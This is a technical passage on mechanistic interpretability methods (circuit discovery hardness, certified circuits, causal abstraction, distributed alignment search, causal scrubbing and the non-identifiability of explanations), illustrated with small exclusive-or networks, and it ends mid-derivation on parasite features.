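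Circuits can be compared with random subgraphs of the trained network, and explanation methods can also be tested on networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. Shi and colleagues' random circuits are one such alternative, but they are easy to beat. A circuit designed to carry out a different algorithm would be a harder test.

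### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers could avoid some of these problems if an algorithm always returned the smallest circuit that meets a stated standard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of this search are intractable even for ordinary multilayer perceptrons, and that approximating the answer is often intractable too. Some of their proofs reduce from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to each other.

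A question about graphs can be turned into a question about circuits by building a network from the graph. The first layer has one neuron for each vertex, and all these neurons have value 1 on the chosen input. The next layer has a neuron ReLU(u + v − 1) for each edge, where u and v are the neurons for its two endpoints. This neuron has value 1 if both endpoint neurons are present and 0 if either is ablated to zero. The output is 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the edge neurons are active.

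A circuit with at most k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden neurons that still outputs 1 exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k. Such a circuit needs at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons, which leaves room for at most k point neurons, and k points can have that many lines among them only if every pair is joined. For k = 10, the circuit has 10 point neurons and 45 line neurons. An algorithm that could always find such a circuit quickly could also solve the clique problem quickly.

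The problem in this example is NP-hard even with only one input and one replacement rule. Requiring the circuit to work for every input adds a "for all" condition like the one that made sufficient reasons harder to find in multilayer networks.

Parameterized complexity can show whether the problem becomes easy when the circuit is small, because it treats the circuit's size k separately from the size of the network. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with everything except k, however fast it grows with k. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two graph problems. Vertex cover asks for k points that touch every line. Any untouched line must have one of its two ends in the answer, so an algorithm can try both ends and repeat, which takes about 2ᵏ attempts. With 1,000 points and k = 10, this is about a thousand attempts. The clique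 problem asks for k points that are all joined to each other. Trying every group of 10 points would take about 10²³ attempts, and no known method makes this problem fixed-parameter tractable.

In the construction above, the circuit's size depends only on k, and the network always has the same few layers. So fixing the circuit's size and the network's depth does not make the search tractable, unless the clique problem is much easier than most researchers believe. Adolfi and colleagues find that many circuit queries stay intractable in this sense when properties of the network or the circuit are fixed.

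A circuit can be easy to find if only one of its neurons has to be essential. If the full network gives the right answer on an input and the empty circuit doesn't, then as neurons are removed one at a time, the answer must become wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step gives the right answer, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to it. Finding this circuit takes at most one run per neuron, but it may be large, and its other neurons may not matter.

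Hardness results of this type concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode graphs, and training may never produce networks like them. The results leave open whether fast algorithms usually find near-minimal circuits in trained language models. Assuming the standard conjectures, they do rule out a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to do so for every network. A researcher whose fast algorithm returns a circuit with 200 edges can't generally tell whether one with 50 edges would have done as well.

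### Circuits with guarantees

An alternative is to give up on the smallest circuit and prove something narrower about the circuit one has. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on automated circuit discovery, takes this approach using neural-network verification. A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a continuous region, where ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For circuits, a natural statement to prove is

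|C(x) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region

If the inputs a and b to the exclusive-or network can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the circuit that keeps h1 and sets h2 to zero matches the full network exactly on infinitely many inputs, because h2 is already zero whenever a + b ≤ 1. If a and b are both at most 0.6, h2 is at most 0.2 and the circuit's error is at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. At (1, 1), the error is 2 and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

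Such a certificate covers one region, one replacement rule and one δ. Setting h2 to its mean of 1/4 instead creates an error of 0.5 wherever a + b ≤ 1. A verifier can also bound the error over a range of replacement values. If h2 can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the error for the same inputs is at most 0.2. This partly addresses the problem that Miller and colleagues identified, since the result no longer depends on a single replacement value. However, it can take a lot of computing time, because exact verification of ReLU networks is intractable in the worst case.

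In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify the stability of a circuit when the data used to find it changes. They work with image classifiers. For example, a researcher might collect pictures of African crocodiles to find the neurons responsible for recognising them. If a few pictures also contain birds, a discovery algorithm may include a neuron that detects birds.

*Certified Circuits* runs an existing discovery algorithm many times on random subsets of the image dataset. It keeps neurons that the algorithm selects consistently and abstains on unstable ones. The certificate guarantees that the decision about a neuron would stay the same after any edits to the dataset, up to a stated number.

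A simplified version of the argument shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose each run includes each picture with probability p, and someone replaces r pictures. A run avoids all r of them with probability (1 − p)ʳ, and a run that avoids them gives the same result as before. The share of runs that select a given neuron can therefore change by at most

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

With p = 0.1 and r = 3, this is 0.27. If more than 77 per cent of runs select a neuron, a majority will still select it after any three replacements. A practical certificate holds only with high probability, because the share has to be estimated from a finite number of runs.

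Anani and colleagues report circuits with up to 80 per cent fewer components and up to 56 per cent higher accuracy than the baselines. Their crocodile circuit kept a neuron for teeth, dropped one for birds and reached 94 per cent accuracy. These gains were measured experimentally and are not guaranteed by the stability certificate. An algorithm that returned the same ten arbitrary neurons for every dataset would be perfectly stable, so faithfulness must be tested separately. Similarly, a verified bound on a circuit's error does not guarantee that slightly different data would produce the same circuit.

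### What separates one circuit from another

Both certificates start from a division of the network into neurons and connections, and concern which of these to keep. The backup heads in GPT-2 show why this division can be hard to interpret. They contribute little to copying names until the usual heads are removed. Whether they belong to the indirect-object circuit depends on whether a circuit includes only what the network normally uses or everything it could use. The circuit's induction heads normally help to continue repeated text, but here their output helps to mark the position of the repeated name, so the same component seems to belong to two mechanisms.

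*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November 2026 essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, argues that this question should be the central one. The essay began from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that training selects, much as natural selection acts on organisms. Its author had expected the boundaries of circuits to be a detail that someone could formalise later. But the picture makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers do not seem consistent with each other.

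The essay tentatively proposes that researchers look for parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together, and call those parts a circuit, rather than choosing components first and then asking how training affects them. The circuit's boundary would then depend on the network's training history instead of a researcher's choice of task. This approach would require records from throughout training, whereas all the tests described above need only the finished network. The essay calls this synthesis incomplete, and it does not yet provide a formula for deciding whether the backup heads belong to the circuit.

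## Causal abstraction as a definition of faithfulness

Circuit tests show which components a behaviour needs, but not what those components compute. For example, Wang and colleagues claim that some attention heads in the circuit for indirect-object identification signal which name occurs twice. If they had found the right heads but misdescribed the signals, the circuit's faithfulness score would be the same. Causal abstraction tests the description as well. A researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm, changes one of its intermediate values, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output.

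### Causal models and the maps between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as deterministic causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables.

The exclusive-or network is a causal model with the variables a, b, h1, h2 and the output y. Its mechanisms are h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. One candidate explanation is an algorithm with two intermediate variables:

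P = a OR b

Q = a AND b

output = P and not Q

Comparing the network with the algorithm takes two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of the algorithm. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if every intervention I that ω covers satisfies

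τ(N_I) = A_ω(I)

Here N_I is the state the network reaches after intervention I, and A_ω(I) is the state the algorithm reaches after the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Supplying an input counts as an intervention, so the condition also covers ordinary runs.

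This condition alone lets τ mix the network's variables freely. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, also requires dividing the network's variables into disjoint sets, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers that τ ignores. A separate function π computes each algorithm variable from its own set. In the example, P gets the set {h1} and equals 1 when h1 is positive, and Q gets {h2} and equals 1 when h2 is positive. The algorithm's output gets {y} and equals 1 when y is at least 0.5.

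These functions determine both maps. The map τ applies each π to its set. An intervention on the network translates into an intervention on the algorithm only if τ maps the network states compatible with the first onto exactly the states compatible with the second. Setting h1 to 2 therefore translates into setting P to 1. If P depended on two neurons, setting only one of them would usually have no translation, because P could still be 0 or 1.

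### Swaps in the exclusive-or network

The functions π need not be defined for every number. If h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0, the network outputs 0.2, which is read as 0. But if π set P to 1 whenever h1 is positive, the algorithm would output 1. No input produces h1 = 0.2, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave π undefined there and use only values that some input produces.

These values come from interchange interventions, in which the researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one variable the value it has on a source input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. In the exclusive-or network, swaps can produce six combinations of h1 and h2.

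| h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Network's answer | P | Q | P and not Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network's answer matches the algorithm's in every row. Four base inputs, four source inputs and two variables give 32 single-variable swaps, and the answers agree in all of them. They also always agree when both variables are swapped at once, from two different sources.

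Ordinary runs produce only three of the six rows: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The other rows can distinguish explanations that match on every ordinary run. For example, suppose the algorithm's last step were "P or Q, but not both". This version has the same intermediate values and output as the original on every input. It differs only when P = 0 and Q = 1, where it outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. Two of the 32 swaps create that combination, so the altered algorithm agrees with the network on only 30.

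A more plausible but still incorrect explanation is that the network counts the ones in its input and outputs 1 if the count is 1. This algorithm computes exclusive-or, and h1 always equals the count, so a probe would read the count from h1 with no error. But if h1 is the algorithm's count variable, replacing its value with its value on the source input should change the network's answer to the source input's answer, and often it does not.

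| Base input | Source count 0 | Source count 1 (two inputs) | Source count 2 | Swaps that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 3 of 4 for each base |
| (1, 1) | agrees | disagrees | agrees | 2 of 4 |

Only 11 of the 16 swaps agree, so this match fails the test. The network also uses h2, which keeps its value from the base input. When the base is (0, 1) and h1 comes from (1, 1), h2 is still 0 and doesn't cancel the 2 in h1, so the network outputs 1. The explanation predicts every output correctly when nothing is swapped, and it correctly identifies a quantity that h1 encodes, but it is wrong about how the network uses h1.

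### Variables spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small network that violates this requirement. It computes "x₁ and x₂" for two bits, but its hidden layer first rotates the input by 20 degrees:

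h1 = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h2 = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network answers 1 if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The obvious algorithm copies each input into its own variable and outputs 1 if both copies are 1. Matching h1 to the copy of x₁ fails. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap changes the algorithm's answer to 1, but the network's sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it still answers 0. If the researcher first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂ again. Swapping the first coordinate and then reversing the researcher's rotation gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer 1. In these rotated coordinates, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap.

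In general, a distributed interchange intervention applies an invertible alignment map R to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse map:

h_new = R⁻¹( (1 − m) ∘ R(h_base) + m ∘ R(h_source) )

The mask m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Distributed abstraction is constructive abstraction of the network after this change of coordinates. In practice R is nearly always a rotation. R needs some restriction, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

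### Searching for the rotation

Researchers originally had to guess which neurons matched which variables. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess could make them miss structure that was there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds the match through training instead.

The researcher first writes the algorithm, chooses a layer, and fixes how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. This partition stays the same throughout. The researcher then draws pairs of base and source inputs and uses the algorithm to compute the correct answer after each swap. Training adjusts the rotation R to minimise

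Σ CE( network's output after the swap through R, algorithm's output after the matching swap )

where the sum runs over the pairs and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network gives the algorithm's answer a high probability. The network's weights do not change. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. Later work, such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), measures it on pairs that training did not use.

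The original experiment used hierarchical equality, a task in which the network sees four objects w, x, y and z and must decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to do this perfectly, then tested whether it implemented the algorithm that computes the two equalities first and then compares them. In the first hidden layer, which has 16 neurons, the search assigned 8 rotated coordinates to each equality and reached an accuracy of 1.00 on its training pairs. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron match closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object also solves the task, but the search's accuracy for it stayed near 0.5, which is chance.

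In another experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". A variable for whether the first word entails the second also reached an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split the variable's subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Apparently the subspace stored the two words, and the network had not yet compared them. The same check on the equality network gave only chance accuracy, so that network had already computed the equality. A perfect score therefore shows that a subspace can play a variable's role, but not that the network has already computed the variable at that layer.

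Searching over rotations can also produce high scores by luck, because a large enough layer with random weights contains directions that happen to change the output in the right way. In networks with random weights, accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when it was far larger than the 16-dimensional input.

### From Alpaca to models with 405 billion parameters

The search needs a separate run for each choice of subspace size, which is impractical when activations have thousands of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) made the sizes learnable and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and two bounds, and asked for "yes" if the price lay between them and "no" otherwise. The researchers tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly.

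| Intermediate variables | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly, and a swap sometimes corrected an error, so accuracy could exceed 0.85. The boundary checks gain 36 to 40 points over their random-rotation baseline, while the other two algorithms gain 10 to 12, a clearer gap than in the raw scores.

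The learned rotation also worked on new prompts. It scored 0.95 when tested with a different pair of bounds from the one used in training, and a rotation trained on "yes" and "no" scored 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" and "False". Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. The rotations found there reached at most 69 per cent accuracy, close to the 66 per cent from always giving the most frequent answer, and fell to 0 on the new prompts. These transfer tests are better evidence than the headline accuracy, because a direction found by luck would be unlikely to pass them.

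Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) says this work made interchange interventions practical beyond small controlled settings. The method is still used regularly. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts through ordinary base-10 addition, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to search for syntactic variables in single directions of the residual stream.

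Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, have since tested causal abstraction on models with up to 405 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B). They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes. Their algorithm first finds the position of the correct drink in the story (first or second), then looks back to retrieve its name.

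One experiment tests these two steps separately. In the base story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the source story, the correct answer is tea, which comes first. If the activation at the last token contains the drink's name, copying that activation from the source run should change the answer to "tea". If it contains only the position, the answer should become "beer", which is the first drink in the base story but the correct answer to neither story. In Llama-3-70B, copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". After layer 56 it gave "tea" in all 80 cases. An explanation in which the model only carries the answer forward would not predict "beer".

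To locate variables inside an activation, Prakash and colleagues learned a mask that selects among fixed directions instead of training a rotation. This makes a spurious match less likely, and they found the same effects when they swapped whole activations, which requires no search. However, they used only 80 stories for each experiment, and the model already answered all of them correctly, so the results do not explain its mistakes.

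Wu and colleagues say that 100 per cent accuracy would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the possibility of other correct structures. Even the exclusive-or network has a second algorithm that passes every swap. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm.

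### Degrees of faithfulness

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and large networks rarely satisfy it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define a graded version with three further ingredients: a function Sim that compares two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic S that summarises the results. The degree of faithfulness is

S[ Sim( τ(N_I), A_ω(I) ) ] for I drawn from the distribution

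Interchange-intervention accuracy is the case in which Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. With these choices, the count explanation of the exclusive-or network scores 11/16. With the minimum in place of the average, it scores 0. If the distribution includes only swaps in which the base and source are the same input, nothing changes inside the network, and the score is 4/4. This is ordinary accuracy, so behavioural faithfulness is a special case of the definition. The theory leaves the choice of Sim, S and the distribution to the user by design. Someone writing a safety case might require perfect agreement on one set of inputs and tolerate errors elsewhere. A claim that an explanation is "faithful under causal abstraction" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three, just as a circuit's score is incomplete without its replacement rule.

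Accuracy is also limited because it compares only final outputs, while the full definition requires every variable in the algorithm to have the right value after the intervention.

### One language for several methods

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues claim in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* that the theory provides a common language for mechanistic interpretability. They translate each method into a question about which small causal model abstracts the network.

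Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is another name for an interchange intervention. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen set of neurons. The total effect of changing the input is the change in the output. The indirect effect is the part that disappears when the chosen neurons are returned to their old values. The neurons completely mediate a given change of input if the two effects are equal. This holds whenever the network has an abstraction of the form input → neurons → output, with no direct link from input to output. In the exclusive-or network, h1 completely mediates the change from (0, 0) to (0, 1), because h2 is 0 for both. It does not completely mediate the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The total effect of that change is 0, but returning h1 to 0 lowers the output from 0 to −2, so the indirect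 effect is 2.

Ablations and circuits correspond to a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the ablation is on. This causal model has no variable for the information that the ablated component carried. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how. Methods that approximate a model from its inputs and outputs alone correspond to a causal model with only those two variables, which leaves out the computation between them.

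In causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders are changes of coordinates, like the rotation R. If an autoencoder reconstructed activations perfectly, the decoder would invert the encoder, and researchers could swap latents as they swap rotated coordinates. Real autoencoders always have some reconstruction error, so they transform the network only approximately.

The theory also defines features without assuming that they are directions. Features are variables that an invertible translation makes available and that researchers can set independently. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must leave only the later value. A single number can contain several such features. For example, changing the tens digit of 47 to 2 and the units digit to 5 gives 25 in either order. This definition specifies when parts are separable, but experiments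 are needed to determine whether a given set of parts is useful.

Steering fits causal abstraction least well. Adding 3 to h1 in the exclusive-or network makes it output 1 on every input. This gives perfect control over the output but reveals nothing about OR or AND. In larger networks, a steering vector can push an activation to values that no input produces. It can also work on an activation that is identical for every input, where an interchange intervention would have no effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues can still describe steering by defining ω on steering interventions, but they say that such an analysis may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

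Expressing a method in terms of causal abstraction shows how strong a claim its results support, but does not make those results more reliable. An excellent score for a circuit supports only a three-variable model with a switch, a much weaker claim than the explanations about names and positions that researchers usually attach to the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by changing what the explanation treats as irrelevant. If an explanation matches h1 to "a OR b", then any two inputs with the same value of "a OR b" should give interchangeable values of h1. The researcher therefore replaces each activation with its value on a random input that gives the matching variable the same value. Activations that the explanation leaves out can take their values from any random input. These replacements should preserve the network's performance if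 the explanation is good. The procedure works backwards from the output through the whole network, so it resamples the important connections as well as the unimportant ones. Redwood Research applied the test to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

For the input (0, 1), the OR-and-AND explanation of the exclusive-or network allows h1 to come from (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), so h1 is 1 or 2. It allows h2 to come from any input except (1, 1), so h2 is 0. The answer is 1 in every case, and the other inputs pass too. The count explanation leaves out h2, so h2 comes from a random input, and the network's accuracy drops to 11/16. This matches the earlier figure because the test creates the same 16 combinations of h1 from one input and h2 from another.

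The altered algorithm, whose last step is "P or Q, but not both", passes scrubbing with a perfect score but fails under interchange interventions. It passes because scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. No input has P = 0 and Q = 1, so the resampled values never correspond to that combination.

Scrubbing can also fail to reject an explanation that includes too much. Suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 each represent the complete input. The only input interchangeable with (0, 1) is then (0, 1) itself, so resampling changes nothing and the explanation would pass for any network. A pass is informative only to the extent that resampling under the explanation can change the activations.

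## Why different explanations can fit the same network

The count explanation of the exclusive-or network failed the swap test because it matched the count to h1 alone. It passes if it matches the count to h1 and h2 together. The pair (h1, h2) equals (0, 0) when the input contains no ones, (1, 0) when it contains one and (2, 1) when it contains two, so the pair determines the count. Swapping the pair replaces the entire hidden layer, so the network gives the source input's answer. The count algorithm predicts the same answer, so all 16 swaps agree. The explanation built from OR and AND also passes all of its swaps, so the network has at least two valid abstractions.

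These two explanations are easy to reconcile because the count is the sum of OR and AND, so the count explanation describes the same hidden layer in less detail. A harder problem is that the OR-and-AND explanation has no unique location in the network. The earlier match read OR from h1, but reading it from h1 − h2 works equally well, because the network's output is (h1 − h2) − h2, which is then OR minus AND. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so that OR is 1 for both. Swapping OR changes h1 from 1 to 2 under the first match and changes nothing under the second. The network's answer is 1 either way, so the swap test can't show which match is right.

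An explanation is identifiable if the evidence a method allows rules out every other explanation, except those stated to be equivalent. Statisticians use the same word for parameters that the data determine uniquely. The location of OR is not identifiable from swaps here, even though the network has only two hidden neurons.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough that the researchers could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive-or. They searched it in two directions.

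In the first search, they ran every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and kept as circuits those that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. In the second search, they began with algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

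| Question | Answer for this network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes exclusive-or? | 85 circuits do so perfectly |
| What do the neurons in one circuit compute? | 536 consistent labellings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network implement? | Both of the algorithms tested match perfectly |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

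So explanations were not unique in any of the four places where a researcher might have expected them to be. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. (These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing.) No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond about four gates reduced them no further.

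These counts overstate the disagreement. The circuit search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit with one harmless connection added is counted as another circuit. But the researchers report that preferring sparser circuits still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

Results about logic gates may not apply to language models, which have far more varied behaviour to explain. As a step toward such models, the researchers studied a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

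### Any algorithm fits if the alignment map is unrestricted

Those searches matched algorithms to groups of neurons. Causal abstraction by itself allows any invertible alignment map, and the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows how little the definition then rules out. Any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

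- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

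The researchers prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but the researchers cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

The exclusive-or network shows where the freedom comes from. (It breaks the second assumption, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activation, but the construction still works.) The altered algorithm "P or Q, but not both" failed two of its 32 swaps. Take an alignment map that sends the three ordinary hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that its coordinates are P and Q. Swaps can create one more pair, P = 0 and Q = 1, which no input produces. The inverse map has to turn this pair into some activation, and the researcher can choose which one without changing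 the network. If it becomes (0, 1), the network outputs −2, which is read as 0, and the original algorithm passes every swap. If it becomes (3, 1), the network outputs 1, and the altered algorithm passes every swap.

The general proof does the same for every swap at once:

1. There are only countably many activations to deal with, and uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give every activation a different number in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. It is a little like storing an entire book in the digits of one number.
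2. The coordinate assigned to a variable then determines that variable's value, and the spare coordinate still identifies the base input.
3. A swap between different inputs combines coordinates that never occur together in an ordinary run. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation, so the proof picks one that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. There are uncountably many suitable activations, so each combination can have its own and the map stays invertible.
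4. The construction is repeated for each layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables.

The alignment map has become a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only the ability to produce each answer from some activation, so a perfect score gives no information about how the network computes.

Linear maps don't allow this freedom in the exclusive-or network. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), swapping only P and swapping only Q produce two new activations. Under any linear map, these add up to the sum of the two original activations. The output is a linear function of the hidden layer and is 0 for both originals, so the two new outputs must also add up to 0. The altered algorithm passes only if both are at least 0.5, so no linear map can make it pass.

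### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find one. The researchers therefore repeated distributed alignment search with three kinds of map: no change of coordinates, a linear map (the usual choice), and an invertible neural network whose power they could vary.

The first test used a small network for the hierarchical-equality task. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer, which seems to show where the network does the computation. With the more powerful maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps still scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

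The language-model experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. A non-linear map reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the random ones. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map can still supply the answers, because a swap between two different inputs nearly always creates a combination of values that no ordinary run produces.

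The most direct test used a network that researchers had trained to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" with an algorithm they had chosen. A, B and C are each an equality between two objects. One algorithm for this task computes the two "and" terms and then combines them with "or". Another computes B and "A or C" and then checks that both are true. The researchers trained the network to follow the first algorithm at its second layer. When they tested that layer with a linear map, the first algorithm scored perfectly and the second scored about 75 per cent. With a non-linear map, this difference almost vanished, so the scores no longer identified the algorithm that the researchers had built in.

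The same researchers emphasise that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a perfect map can be learned from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable, stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map. When trained on 1,000 swaps, the map had enough capacity to memorise the answers and scored over 99 per cent on those same swaps. With 1.28 million swaps, it couldn't memorise them all and did not get past 55 per cent even on the training set.

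### Linear maps can mislead too

Most studies use rotations, which the theorem does not cover. But Makelov and colleagues had already described one way that rotations can mislead, which they called an interpretability illusion. For example, suppose a network takes an input bit a, has a hidden layer of three neurons, r = a, u = a and d = 0, and outputs r + 2d. The network copies a to its output through r. The neuron u does not affect the output, and d is zero in every ordinary run.

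Suppose we now swap the part of the activation that lies along the direction halfway between u and d. With a = 0 in the base and a = 1 in the source, the swap adds 1/2 to both u and d, and the output rises from 0 to 1. With the inputs reversed, it subtracts 1/2 from both, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Every swap gives the output that the algorithm "store a, then copy it" predicts. However, the swap never changes r, the neuron the network actually uses. It moves information from a neuron that nothing reads into a normally inactive path.

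Makelov's team considered such interventions unfaithful because they use directions that have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues replied, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), that the direction in which a network stores a genuine variable can also have a component with no effect on later layers. If the network above had stored a in both u and d, for instance, the halfway direction would be the right one to swap, even though u has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues also pointed out, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, that the disputed explanations still allow people to predict and control the model. That is a good defence if prediction and control are the goal, but it leaves open whether the explanation describes the path that the network normally uses.

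Sutter and colleagues think the real fault is the link between two unrelated directions, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output when someone moves the activation along it. The alignment map uses differences along the discriminative direction to push the activation along the steering direction, although the network does not connect the two. The u-and-d example is the special case in which later layers ignore the discriminative direction.

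They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever the activations are separated well enough. Suppose that a swap pushes the activation along the steering direction by c times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. The factor c has to satisfy two requirements:

- A swap between the two groups of inputs must push far enough to change the output. If the groups lie beyond +D and −D, they differ by at least 2D. If the output changes at ±t on the steering direction and no activation lies further out than m, then c × 2D must exceed m + t.
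- A swap within one group must not change the output. If members of a group differ by at most s, and every activation is at least g away from the nearest point where the output changes, then c × s must be less than g.

A suitable c exists if

g/s > (m + t)/(2D)

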